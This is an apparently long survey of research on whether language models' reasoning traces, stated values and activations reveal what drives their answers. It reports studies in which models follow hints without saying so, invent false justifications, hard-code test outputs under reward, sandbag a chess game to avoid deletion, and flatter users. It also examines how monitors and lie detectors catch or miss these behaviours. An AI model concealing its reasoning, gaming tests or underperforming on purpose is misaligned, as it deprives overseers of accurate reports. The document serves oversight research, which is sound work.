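Just as Mittal left out opaque rules, Mahajan and colleagues left out neutral answers when they ranked models' stated values. Those values matched the models' choices in dilemmas better when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers.

Suppose a model strongly favors truthfulness over creativity but is nearly indifferent between privacy and justice. If it has to choose between privacy and justice, it will pick one for a trivial reason, perhaps the wording, and that pick will affect the ranking as much as the strong preference does. A neutral option removes the weak comparison, so the ranking is based on strong preferences, which are more likely to carry over to the dilemmas.

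When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the match disappeared for many models. Some small Mistral models gave neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas, which left too few choices to rank. A correlation near zero in this format may just reflect this lack of choices, so it doesn't show that a model acts against its values.

The answer format also affects whether more capable models look more consistent. Mahajan and colleagues had capability scores for 16 of their 24 models. When only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, more capable models made choices that more closely matched what they said (a rank correlation of 0.58). When every question forced a choice, the correlation was −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero.

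The right format probably depends on what the model will be used for. An agent that must either send an email or not send it can't answer "depends", so forced choices are a reasonable test of its conduct. A chatbot can ask a follow-up question, so a test that forbids this will make it look more decisive than it is. Neither use seems to give much reason to force a choice on the abstract questions, where "it depends" is often the accurate answer.

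Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt and telling it to follow the ranking strictly. This didn't work reliably. A few small models' choices moved closer to their stated values, but Claude models' choices moved further away.

### Hypothetical choices and completed tasks

In those dilemmas, a model reads that it is, for example, an AI system monitoring a clinical trial, and picks one of two actions without doing any actual monitoring. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of test, with 1,225 pairs of questions that each match an opinion with a situation. In one pair, the first question is whether all children should have to finish their education before they start work, and the second casts the model as a career counselor with a struggling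 student. GPT-4-Turbo's two answers matched 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random picking.

Wang and colleagues objected to an earlier study because a hypothetical choice is just another statement, and the same objection applies to both of these. A mismatch shows only that the model's statements are inconsistent with each other, though that might matter to someone who wants its advice. Mittal's audit avoids the objection because the models actually produced or withheld what the prompt asked for. When DeepSeek wrote the post about Hinduism, that was actual behavior, even though nobody was going to publish the post.

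In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job and then do the one they chose. Models picked the shorter version more often when the job was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and all 20 models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

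These are better records of conduct than answers to dilemmas, but they don't measure a gap between stated and actual preferences, because the researchers never asked the models what they would prefer. The models also had to choose, so some of the preferences could be weak ones that a neutral option would have filtered out.

The models may also have realized that they were in an experiment. Wang and colleagues accept that this could have influenced their results, but think it matters less than usual because the choices they gave the models have no obvious right answer. Refusal tests do have one, so a model that recognizes a SORRY-Bench prompt as a test might refuse it and then help a real user who asks for the same thing. Mittal's scores would then be too generous.

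## Hints that change an answer but go unmentioned in the reasoning

Researchers can check a model's self-report against counts of what the model does. A reasoning trace is harder to check because researchers have no separate record of how the model reached its answer. In hint experiments, they add a hint to the prompt and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they know the hint was at least one influence and can check whether the trace mentions it.

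### One question asked twice

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions. One was about the percentage of Americans in 2019 who thought it very important to have media free of government censorship. Suppose a model picks C. Young then repeats the question in a new prompt, with an added line claiming that unauthorized access to the answer key has shown the correct answer to be B, a wrong option Young picked at random. If the model now answers B, Young counts the hint as having influenced it and checks whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint. If the model stays with C or moves to D, Young excludes the case.

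faithfulness rate = (switched cases where the trace mentions the hint) / (all cases that switched to the hinted answer)

If 30 of 100 answers switch and 21 of those 30 traces mention the hint, the rate is 21/30, or 0.70.

The formula leaves out how often a model follows hints. A model that follows one hint in a thousand and doesn't mention it scores 0, while a model that follows every hint and mentions most of them scores well. Models that are more easily swayed by hints don't seem to conceal their influence more often. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested 11 models and found that the most easily swayed, Gemini 3 Flash, was average at concealing it. GPT-5.5 concealed the most but was only moderately easy to sway.

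The formula also covers only the planted hint. Whether a trace mentions the hint doesn't establish whether it describes the other steps accurately.

### From biased prompts to reasoning models

The design goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). According to Young's summary, the study biased the prompts, for example by making the sample answers follow a positional pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations never mentioned the bias.

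In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut it short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots, then asked for the final answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning.

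That last result is less worrying than it sounds. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that more questions are easy for a larger model, and a model doesn't need written reasoning to answer an easy question. The essay compares the model to a person whose voice is controlled by a machine until the last word of a sentence. If the machine makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, they may still finish with "French" because they already know the answer.

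In 2025 Anthropic gave two reasoning models hints and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic also rewarded models during training for picking wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often made up an argument for the wrong answer. This is the more worrying of the two experiments, because a flaw in the grading of an ordinary training task could reward a model in the same way. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning.

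### Twelve models and two judges

*Lie to Me* applied the method to models whose weights anyone can download. The five kinds of hint that added text to the prompt produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the reasoning traces for these answers acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

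DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. So the difference between the two studies doesn't show that models have become more open about the hints they use.

Young's results depended heavily on the choice of judge. The second judge searched each trace for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. Its overall rate was 82.6%. For a hint that attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, the rate was 97.3% under this judge, the highest of the five hints, but 53.9% under Claude, the second-lowest. A likely reason is that the phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

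Young says that the models' relative rankings are stable across the judges, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first. Which judge is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. A bare mention may be enough to alert someone watching for misuse of an answer key, but not to show someone why the model chose its answer.

Claude's lowest rate, 35.5%, was for a hint claiming that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. Coincidence may account for part of this. Any change to a prompt can make an unsure model switch to another option, in which case the hint's claim had no influence that the trace could have mentioned. When Young only moved the target option to the top of the list, without adding text, 186 of about 6,000 answers switched to it. If answers switch by chance at a similar rate, coincidence could explain up to about a quarter of the 650 switches that followed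 the earlier-conversation hint.

### The reasoning trace compared with the visible answer

Users often see only the answer that follows the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) went back to the same experiment, with a slightly different count of 10,506 cases, and searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words linked to the hint.

| Hint mentioned in the trace | Hint mentioned in the visible answer | Share of cases |
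|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

On the censorship question, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B repeated the line about unauthorized access in its trace and concluded that it should answer B, but its visible answer was only the letter. DeepSeek R1 cited the answer key in both its trace and its visible answer.

The 55.4% figure probably overstates how common concealment is. Among the models with the largest gap between trace and answer, most of the cases Young read ended with only a letter, and the prompt had told the models to select exactly one answer. Such an answer contains no explanation that could be false.

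Other answers were misleading. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek R1's trace included medical grounds for option B. The hint pointed to D, and the visible answer defended D by claiming that diabetics produce more dilute urine, so fewer minerals build up on the catheter. That explanation appeared nowhere in the trace. Step-3.5-Flash also chose D and credited "the given information", without saying that this was supposedly a stolen answer key. Young read just over 60 cases and doesn't report how common such answers were.

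The 11.8% with no mention in either place is probably too low. The search counted ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent" as mentions of certain hints, and a trace several thousand tokens long may contain them by chance. On nearly the same cases, Claude found no acknowledgment of the hint's influence in about 30% of traces. The search could also miss paraphrases, which would inflate the 11.8% figure.

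Even so, the table is a good reason to give overseers the raw trace. By this measure, an overseer who reads only answers would find the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for one who also reads traces.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

Because a model has a limited number of layers, it has to write down the intermediate results of longer calculations. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) uses this to argue that if using a hint takes a long calculation, some of that calculation has to appear in the reasoning trace. The hint doesn't have to appear if the model can use it without writing anything, and the trace may then be a justification added afterwards.

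One study gave Gemini models two kinds of hint. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate it. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They followed complex hints only slightly more often than chance, and when they did, they often wrote out the steps of the calculation.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) provides stronger evidence. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's work were trivial for every model it tested. METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and paired them with math problems that the models failed in all ten attempts without help. One clue was a note in a software log giving the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. A model that answered 4,056 had almost certainly used the clue.

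Among 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three where the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. This standard is looser than Young's, because a trace could pass by showing the right calculation even if the model claimed that the numbers came from a dream. When METR checked only whether the trace mentioned the clue, the models did not mention it reliably, even when the clue was complex.

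METR also had OpenAI's o3 model read the traces without seeing the clues and decide whether the other model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those where it hadn't. It did about as well on trivial clues, so a trace can reveal a shortcut without mentioning it. But these were hard math problems with free-form answers, and faking a derivation for one is much harder than inventing a reason for choosing D on a medical exam. The detector would also raise about 38 false alarms for each real case if one run in a thousand used a clue.

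The models METR tested also tended to ignore the clues, so the researchers encouraged the models to use them with a prompt they call rather unnatural. That prompt may have made the models more open about the clues.

Dhoot and colleagues repeated the simpler Emmons experiment on models from six families. They measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 0.03 to 0.38 for simple hints and fell close to zero for most models when the hints were complex. Most models rarely followed the complex hints, so they had little to disclose, and the drop isn't evidence that their traces became more revealing. It is unclear from the experiment whether these models were unable to decode the hints or disinclined to use them. Claude Opus 4.8 is more informative because it often followed complex hints and almost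 always disclosed doing so.

Models also differ in how hard a task must be before they need to write out their reasoning. Written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at multiplying large numbers by roughly 50 percentage points, and Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A developer therefore can't assume that a task that forces one model to show its work will also force a stronger one to.

Many models showed their work even when they didn't need to. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training, in which case different training could remove it. They followed one model family, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. After training on worked examples, the model often followed hints and was most open about doing so. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, it followed fewer hints but left a larger share of those unmentioned.

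### Influences with no steps of their own

A model may need written reasoning to complete a task but not to use the particular factor that worries an overseer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) showed this with medical records. Small open models had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers kept only the cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without writing its reasoning. They then deleted one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared many runs with and without it.

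minimum share of correct answers influenced by the fact = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ is the rate without it. If deleting the patient's sex lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%, the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. For the model Qwen3-8B, this minimum share averaged 19% for sex and 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The model almost never used either fact in its reasoning traces.

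The patient's sex seems to have influenced the model's reasoning, not just its final answer, even though the reasoning never discussed it. When the researchers left sex out of the record during the reasoning and added it only once the model had settled on an answer, it produced only about 7% of the full effect. The same test for thyroxine produced 14%. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the general point that a reasoning trace can be necessary for an answer and still omit information from the prompt that mattered.

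The argument from necessary reasoning explains why simple hints so often go unmentioned, and it gives overseers a good reason to read traces for long, complicated plans such as covert sabotage. It doesn't help a compliance officer whose bank uses a model to rank loan applications, because a postcode can sway a ranking, as a patient's sex swayed a diagnosis, without any calculation that the model needs to write down. Bürger and colleagues tested models of up to 31 billion parameters, so larger models might disclose more, but the argument gives no reason to expect that they would.

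### A poker player's reasoning and its bets

Some studies find cases where a model reasons toward one action and takes another. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) examined this with three models playing Texas Hold'em poker. Wang first inferred each model's conclusion by searching its reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", and this conclusion contradicted the action in 22% to 33% of the decisions that the search could interpret. When the models had to state their decision on a separate line, the figure fell to between 0% and 1.8%.

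The phrase search had often picked the wrong conclusion. A player who considers calling but decides to raise mentions both, and the search could take either as the decision. A study that infers conclusions this way could report widespread hypocrisy where there is hardly any. The near-zero figure is also limited evidence of consistency, because the models wrote the decision line just before the action, when it is easy to be consistent.

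Wang found a larger problem earlier in the reasoning. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its chance of winning, the pot odds (the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in), a betting rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). In one hand, the model put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It correctly worked out that it should raise above 0.30, but decided that 0.42 was "not significantly above" that and called.

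Errors of this type made up 65% of the wrong decisions that Wang could interpret. Badly wrong estimates of the chance of winning made up only 19%.

### Omitted causes, false accounts and invalid steps

The diagnosis traces omit a cause of the answer, though what they contain may be accurate. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that we should expect such omissions, because training rewards a trace for producing intermediate results that help with the answer and gives no extra reward for listing every influence.

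Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments mistake incomplete reasoning traces for unfaithful ones. They took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint but that didn't mention it, and gave them to the model with the hint removed. The traces still pushed the model toward the hinted answer, which is good evidence that such traces can carry part of a hint's effect. But they don't help a reader who wants to find the hint.

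Their other experiment is less convincing. They sampled many traces for each question and counted a success if any of them mentioned the hint. With 16 traces per question, one Gemma model reached nearly 90% for the professor hint. A 13% chance of a mention in each trace would produce that figure, and an overseer usually has only one trace. Extra samples made little difference for the smaller models when the hint was in metadata or visual marks.

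A false explanation is worse for an overseer than an omission, because the overseer may believe it. DeepSeek R1 gave a false explanation about dilute urine, and Claude said it carried the 1 when it had added by another method. Comparing R1's reasoning trace with its answer exposed its false explanation. That comparison fails when the trace itself contains the made-up reason, as it often did in Anthropic's reward experiment.

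In the poker example, the reasoning is wrong, but the model appears to act on it. A reader can catch the error from the trace alone by checking whether 0.42 is greater than 0.30. Comparing only the stated decision with the action would not reveal it.

The faulty comparison may not have led the model to call, though. In 97% of the cases where the model misapplied a rule, the rule implied a raise and the model did something more cautious. Random errors in logic would go both ways. The model may have been inclined to play cautiously from the start and fitted the comparison to that choice, in which case the trace is a false account of the decision after all. Wang could test this by editing the numbers in the trace and letting the model continue. If it still called with a stated 0.70 chance of winning, the comparison probably had little to do with the decision. Evidence from the model's activations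 about when it settled on calling would also help.

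## Reading from internal activity when a model has settled on its answer

To find out from a model's activations when it settled on a decision, such as the poker player's call, researchers usually train a probe.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know, partway through a reasoning trace, whether a model will answer yes or no. The researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves its activations at one layer and one point in each trace, and labels each saved list of numbers 1 if the model went on to answer yes and 0 if it answered no. A program then looks for weights that turn the lists into the right labels:

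score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The program adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities are as close to the labels as possible. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this example uses two. With weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, activations of 1.2 and 0.4 give a score of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. Activations of 0.3 and 0.9 give a score of −0.8 and a probability of 31%. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by chance.

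A probe that passes this test shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A model that has just read a loan application probably encodes the applicant's postcode, so a probe could find it even if the postcode doesn't affect the ranking.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. One such intervention, *direction ablation*, targets the pattern d that represents the property:

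new h = h − α(h · d)d

Here h · d measures how much of the pattern h contains, and α sets the strength. If h is (1.2, 0.4) and d is (1, 0), a strength of 1 removes the pattern and leaves (0, 0.4). A strength of 10 gives (−10.8, 0.4), which pushes the model hard in the opposite direction. If the answer changes at that strength, the model may simply have broken down.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is fixed

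Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B would eventually choose. Ordinary linear probes scored near chance, probably because no single token's activations reliably hold the answer throughout a long trace. *Attention probes*, which take a weighted average over all the tokens so far and learn the weights, worked much better.

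The researchers compared the probes with two other methods. In *forced answering*, they cut the trace short and made the model answer at once. In the other, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and name the option it pointed to, if any.

On MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, while Gemini caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance. They then improved at almost the same rate for R1, but for GPT-OSS a gap remained, about half the size of its gap on MMLU.

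In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe was at least 90% confident at the first step and stayed there to the end. One of these traces was for a question about the meaning of "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in B did not change.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*, which seems too strong. Someone with a 90% hunch may sensibly check the alternatives and keep the hunch. The comparison also favors the probe, because the probe always had to pick an option and Gemini could decline. Forced answering is better evidence because it tests behavior. On many easy questions, R1 would have given the same answer if stopped at the beginning, so it didn't need most of the trace.

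Expressions of doubt appear to be only a rough guide to whether a question is still open. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking made up 4.5% of steps in R1's less confident MMLU traces and 2.0% in the highly confident ones. That difference is real, but it falls well short of the claim in the paper's summary that these moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe. The researchers also found that neither a written change of mind nor a shift in the probe consistently came first.

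### Comparing commitment and text at every step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at the timing in more detail in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks in math, logic, planning, general knowledge and science. They mainly used the *logit lens* instead of training a probe. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, which gives a probability for each possible next token as if that layer were the last.

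At each step, they counted the model as committed if the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They counted the trace as having reached the answer once the correct answer had appeared in the text. Their agreement score is the share of steps where these two labels match. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the lens probability is above 0.3 from step 3 onward, and the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The labels differ at steps 3 to 7, so the score is 50%.

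The average score was 61.9%. Scores depended more on the task than on the model, and ranged from 4% for one Qwen model on planning puzzles to over 90% for some models on logic and general knowledge. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types.

| Type | What happens at the mismatch | Share of 168,302 detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The lens probability barely changes | 58.0% |
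| Hidden reasoning | The lens probability jumps, with no matching change in the text | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The lens and the text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | They disagree for a while, then agree again without a written correction | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The lens commits at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models usually commit to an answer and then keep writing. The 58% figure doesn't establish this, because a confabulated step must have a flat lens probability but not necessarily a high one. The category therefore also includes steps where the text already contains the answer but the lens doesn't yet detect it. Such steps may be common on their general-knowledge benchmark, where the answer tended to appear in the text before the lens passed the threshold. One Gemma model compresses its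 output probabilities, and all 5,880 of its mismatches were in this category. In a sample of 314 traces, the lens probability stayed above 0.3 at every confabulated step, but the sample included only 1,704 of nearly 100,000 such steps.

Because this method tracks the correct answer, it also records no commitment when a model is set on a wrong answer from the start. The lens may also reflect the word the model is about to write more than what the model has worked out. In one math trace, a Qwen model wrote a derivation that gave 16 while the lens showed a probability of zero for 16. The probability reached 1 only at the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

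### What happened when the researchers intervened

Li and colleagues used direction ablation to test whether the pattern they were reading affects the answer. The effect was largest in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which switched between right and wrong on 55% of the planning puzzles, though there were only 20 puzzles. On the hard science questions, no model switched on more than 10%. They tried ablation strengths from 1 to 10 and reported results for whichever changed the answer's probability most. At the higher strengths, the model sometimes repeated a fragment of the answer, so some of the switches may come from general damage to the model. Ablating a random pattern at the same strength would show how many.

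Next they cut traces short at a confabulated step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut at a random step, which they take as a sign that the model didn't need the rest of the trace. But they had picked the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, and cutting there should give high accuracy whatever the step contains. Compared with cuts one or two steps away, the advantage was 2.8 points, and it disappeared on the competition math and hard science questions.

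The most convincing test replaced the text of one confabulated step with text from another trace and left the rest of the trace unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The model seems to make little use of confabulated steps, although replacing any single step did little harm. A symbolic logic benchmark was the exception, with a drop of 8.8 points.

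The paper also reports that written reasoning helped most on the tasks with the lowest agreement scores (correlation −0.42), but without the planning puzzles the correlation is +0.09. Models solve almost none of these puzzles without written reasoning and over 94% with it. It is hard to see why a model would need written reasoning if it had settled on the answer at the first step. The answers are invented words such as "wumpus", and the lens may be reacting to word fragments that appear throughout the puzzle.

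The two studies agree most closely on hard questions. Boppana and colleagues found that R1's trace and its internal answer developed together on these questions, and Li and colleagues found no benefit from cutting the trace at a confabulated step. This fits METR's finding that traces are informative when a model needs them. The case for early commitment on easy questions is also good, but it rests mostly on forced answering and on the fact that Boppana and colleagues tracked the answer the model actually gave.

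### Information that goes through the trace or around it

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* concerns the route from prompt to answer more than the timing. It sets three conditions for a faithful trace. The trace must be *sufficient*, so that the answer can be predicted from it alone. It must be *complete*, so that the prompt adds nothing further to the prediction. And it must be *necessary*, so that changing it changes the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, the first two are:

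sufficient: H(A | C) is low

complete: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the extra information the prompt provides. One way to estimate completeness is to block the model's attention to the prompt while it answers and measure how much its answer probabilities change. Another is to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. If the sensitivities add up to 6 for the prompt, 3 for the trace and 1 for the answer, the prompt's share is 0.6, which suggests that much of the information reaches the answer without passing through the trace.

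The researchers checked the measures on two models that had followed hints. Four AI judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 54%. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful, but a necessity measure that hides the trace from the model ranked the DeepSeek model higher. This is a weak check, because a measure that ranked models at random would order two of them correctly half the time.

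These measures can also miss omissions like the one in the thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues. The patient's sex affected the model's answers mostly through its reasoning, so the reasoning traces could score well on completeness even though a doctor reading them would learn nothing about the role of sex.

The same framework can guide training. In one experiment, small Gemma models repaired code and earned rewards for passing visible tests. They learned to hard-code the expected outputs, and after ordinary training they almost never disclosed this in their traces. When the researchers let only the trace tokens directly shape the model's updates, the models disclosed the hard-coding far more often. This narrowed the gap between what the models said and what they did, but they still cheated much as before.

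### How important a step looks and how much it matters

Even a trace that carries the right information may not show a reader which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by resampling. They restarted a model 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

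importance = share reaching the answer after the step − share before it

In one geometry trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, which did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote a similar-looking sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. It then found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Only about 2% of the steps in the main test had a clear effect. AI judges that read the traces were poor at finding these steps. The best scored about a ninth of the noise ceiling on problems like those in the training set. Specially trained models reached roughly half the ceiling on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a right one. The wrong traces may have been easier because their decisive step was often the last, where the model simply announced an answer.

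A step can score zero even when the answer depends on it. If a model always works out a subtotal correctly, restarting it just before that step makes no difference to the result. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but they seem to overlook a related point when they compare models. With reasoning switched on, the share of traces that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%, and they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But their restarts let the model keep reasoning, so likely success at the first step doesn't show that the model already had the answer. Forcing it to answer at that point, without further reasoning, could show whether it did.

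### A detector for unfaithful traces and its labels

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to classify whole traces as faithful or unfaithful. It uses the *Jacobian lens*, a tool from Anthropic that translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to say. The researchers found words whose patterns were stronger in faithful traces, then measured where those patterns appeared, how strong they were, and how they changed across layers and over the trace. The detector turned these measurements into a probability using the same kind of formula as the linear probe.

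Across five datasets, the detector had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.74, compared with about 0.65 for the best competing method and 0.5 for guessing. When the researchers applied the detector unchanged to a different dataset, it kept 88% to 90% of its accuracy. Since guessing would achieve nearly 70% of the original accuracy, the detector lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing.

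The detector also usually reads activations from a different model than the one that wrote the trace. Wang and colleagues took traces from a range of models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and replayed them through two small open models. So they mostly measured how one model processes another's reasoning, which may help to spot suspicious text but can't reveal what the original model computed and left out of its trace.

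The lens itself adds noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of the text positions used to build the lens corrupt the result, and offer an improved version that also filters out spurious words.

Getting reliable labels is a bigger difficulty. Boppana and colleagues trained a probe to predict a model's answer, so they could label each example with the answer the model eventually gave. Nobody can observe faithfulness that way, so researchers have to label traces using something else they can observe. In one of the five datasets, every trace follows a misleading hint, and a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. The words that best identified faithful traces in that dataset included "text", "provided" and "statement", which a model might well use when it mentions a hint. The detector may have learned to recognize such mentions, which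 a reader could find without looking at activations.

For the other four datasets, expert annotators judged the traces. They agreed closely, but they could still be wrong. Du and colleagues' results suggest that AI readers, at least, can tell only part of what a step contributed from its text. A detector trained on such judgments learns what looks unfaithful to a careful reader, and would probably miss a plausible trace that leaves out a postcode. Reliable labels are also scarce for deception probes.

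Experiments that delete facts from the input, as the thyroid study did, could provide better labels. These labels take a lot of resources to produce, cover only the factors someone thought to delete, and apply more to groups of traces than to single traces. Still, a detector that predicted these labels for new kinds of omission would be much more persuasive than one that agrees with annotators.

### How far researchers trust these tools

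Interpretability researchers have been lowering their ambitions while using their tools more. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models toward solving specific safety problems. A year later, Anthropic's team said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months over its older goal of fully explaining how models work.

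One reason to read a model's internal activity is that its written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, models will need written reasoning for fewer tasks, and overseers will be less able to rely on hard tasks forcing models to show their work. Investigations of misconduct also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the team now uses its tools in these investigations.

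Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

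## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lies they were not trained on

Lies are as hard to label reliably as unfaithful reasoning, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes something else, and nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) inferred beliefs from contradictions, then trained models to recognize their own lies and tested them on kinds of lies left out of the training.

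### Labeling lies by contradiction

The researchers first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded the answer as its belief, then put the model under pressure and asked again. In one example, the model plays the spokesperson for a famous family. It answers yes when asked plainly whether a family member was convicted of a crime in 2021, but when an admirer of the family asks whether the rumor is true, it answers that the charges were dropped. Each such contradiction was a candidate lie, which GPT-5 then reviewed with access to the correct answers and other background data.

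The team built twelve settings and collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families. These were the main kinds:

| Kind of lie | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual | The spokesperson denies a conviction that the model knows about |
| Sandbagging | A chess model faces deletion if it plays too well, and picks a worse move |
| Unfaithful reasoning | The model picks a wrong answer marked with a star and gives a different reason |
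| Roleplay | A drug company's media specialist blames a recall on packaging |
| Sycophancy | The model drops its own answer to agree with a user |
| Self-sycophancy | The model judges a message differently when it appears to be its own |
| Debate | The model follows an instruction to lie and defends the lie under questioning |

The researchers made detectors by finetuning Gemma 3 models on transcripts that ended with a question such as "Did you lie?", which the models had to answer with A for yes or B for no. They trained the detectors on half of the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half.

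They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Suppose a detector scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers at 0.5 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in three of the four pairings of a lie with an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Finetuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the AUROC on new kinds reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without finetuning. Neither more training nor more kinds of lie in the training data closed the gap between familiar and new kinds.

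Detectors transferred best between lies that looked alike. Those trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others, and training on false denials of being able to work with ASCII text helped detectors catch deliberate chess mistakes. Apart from that case, detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, such as agreement with the user, more than anything about deceit.

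### Asking a model whether it lied

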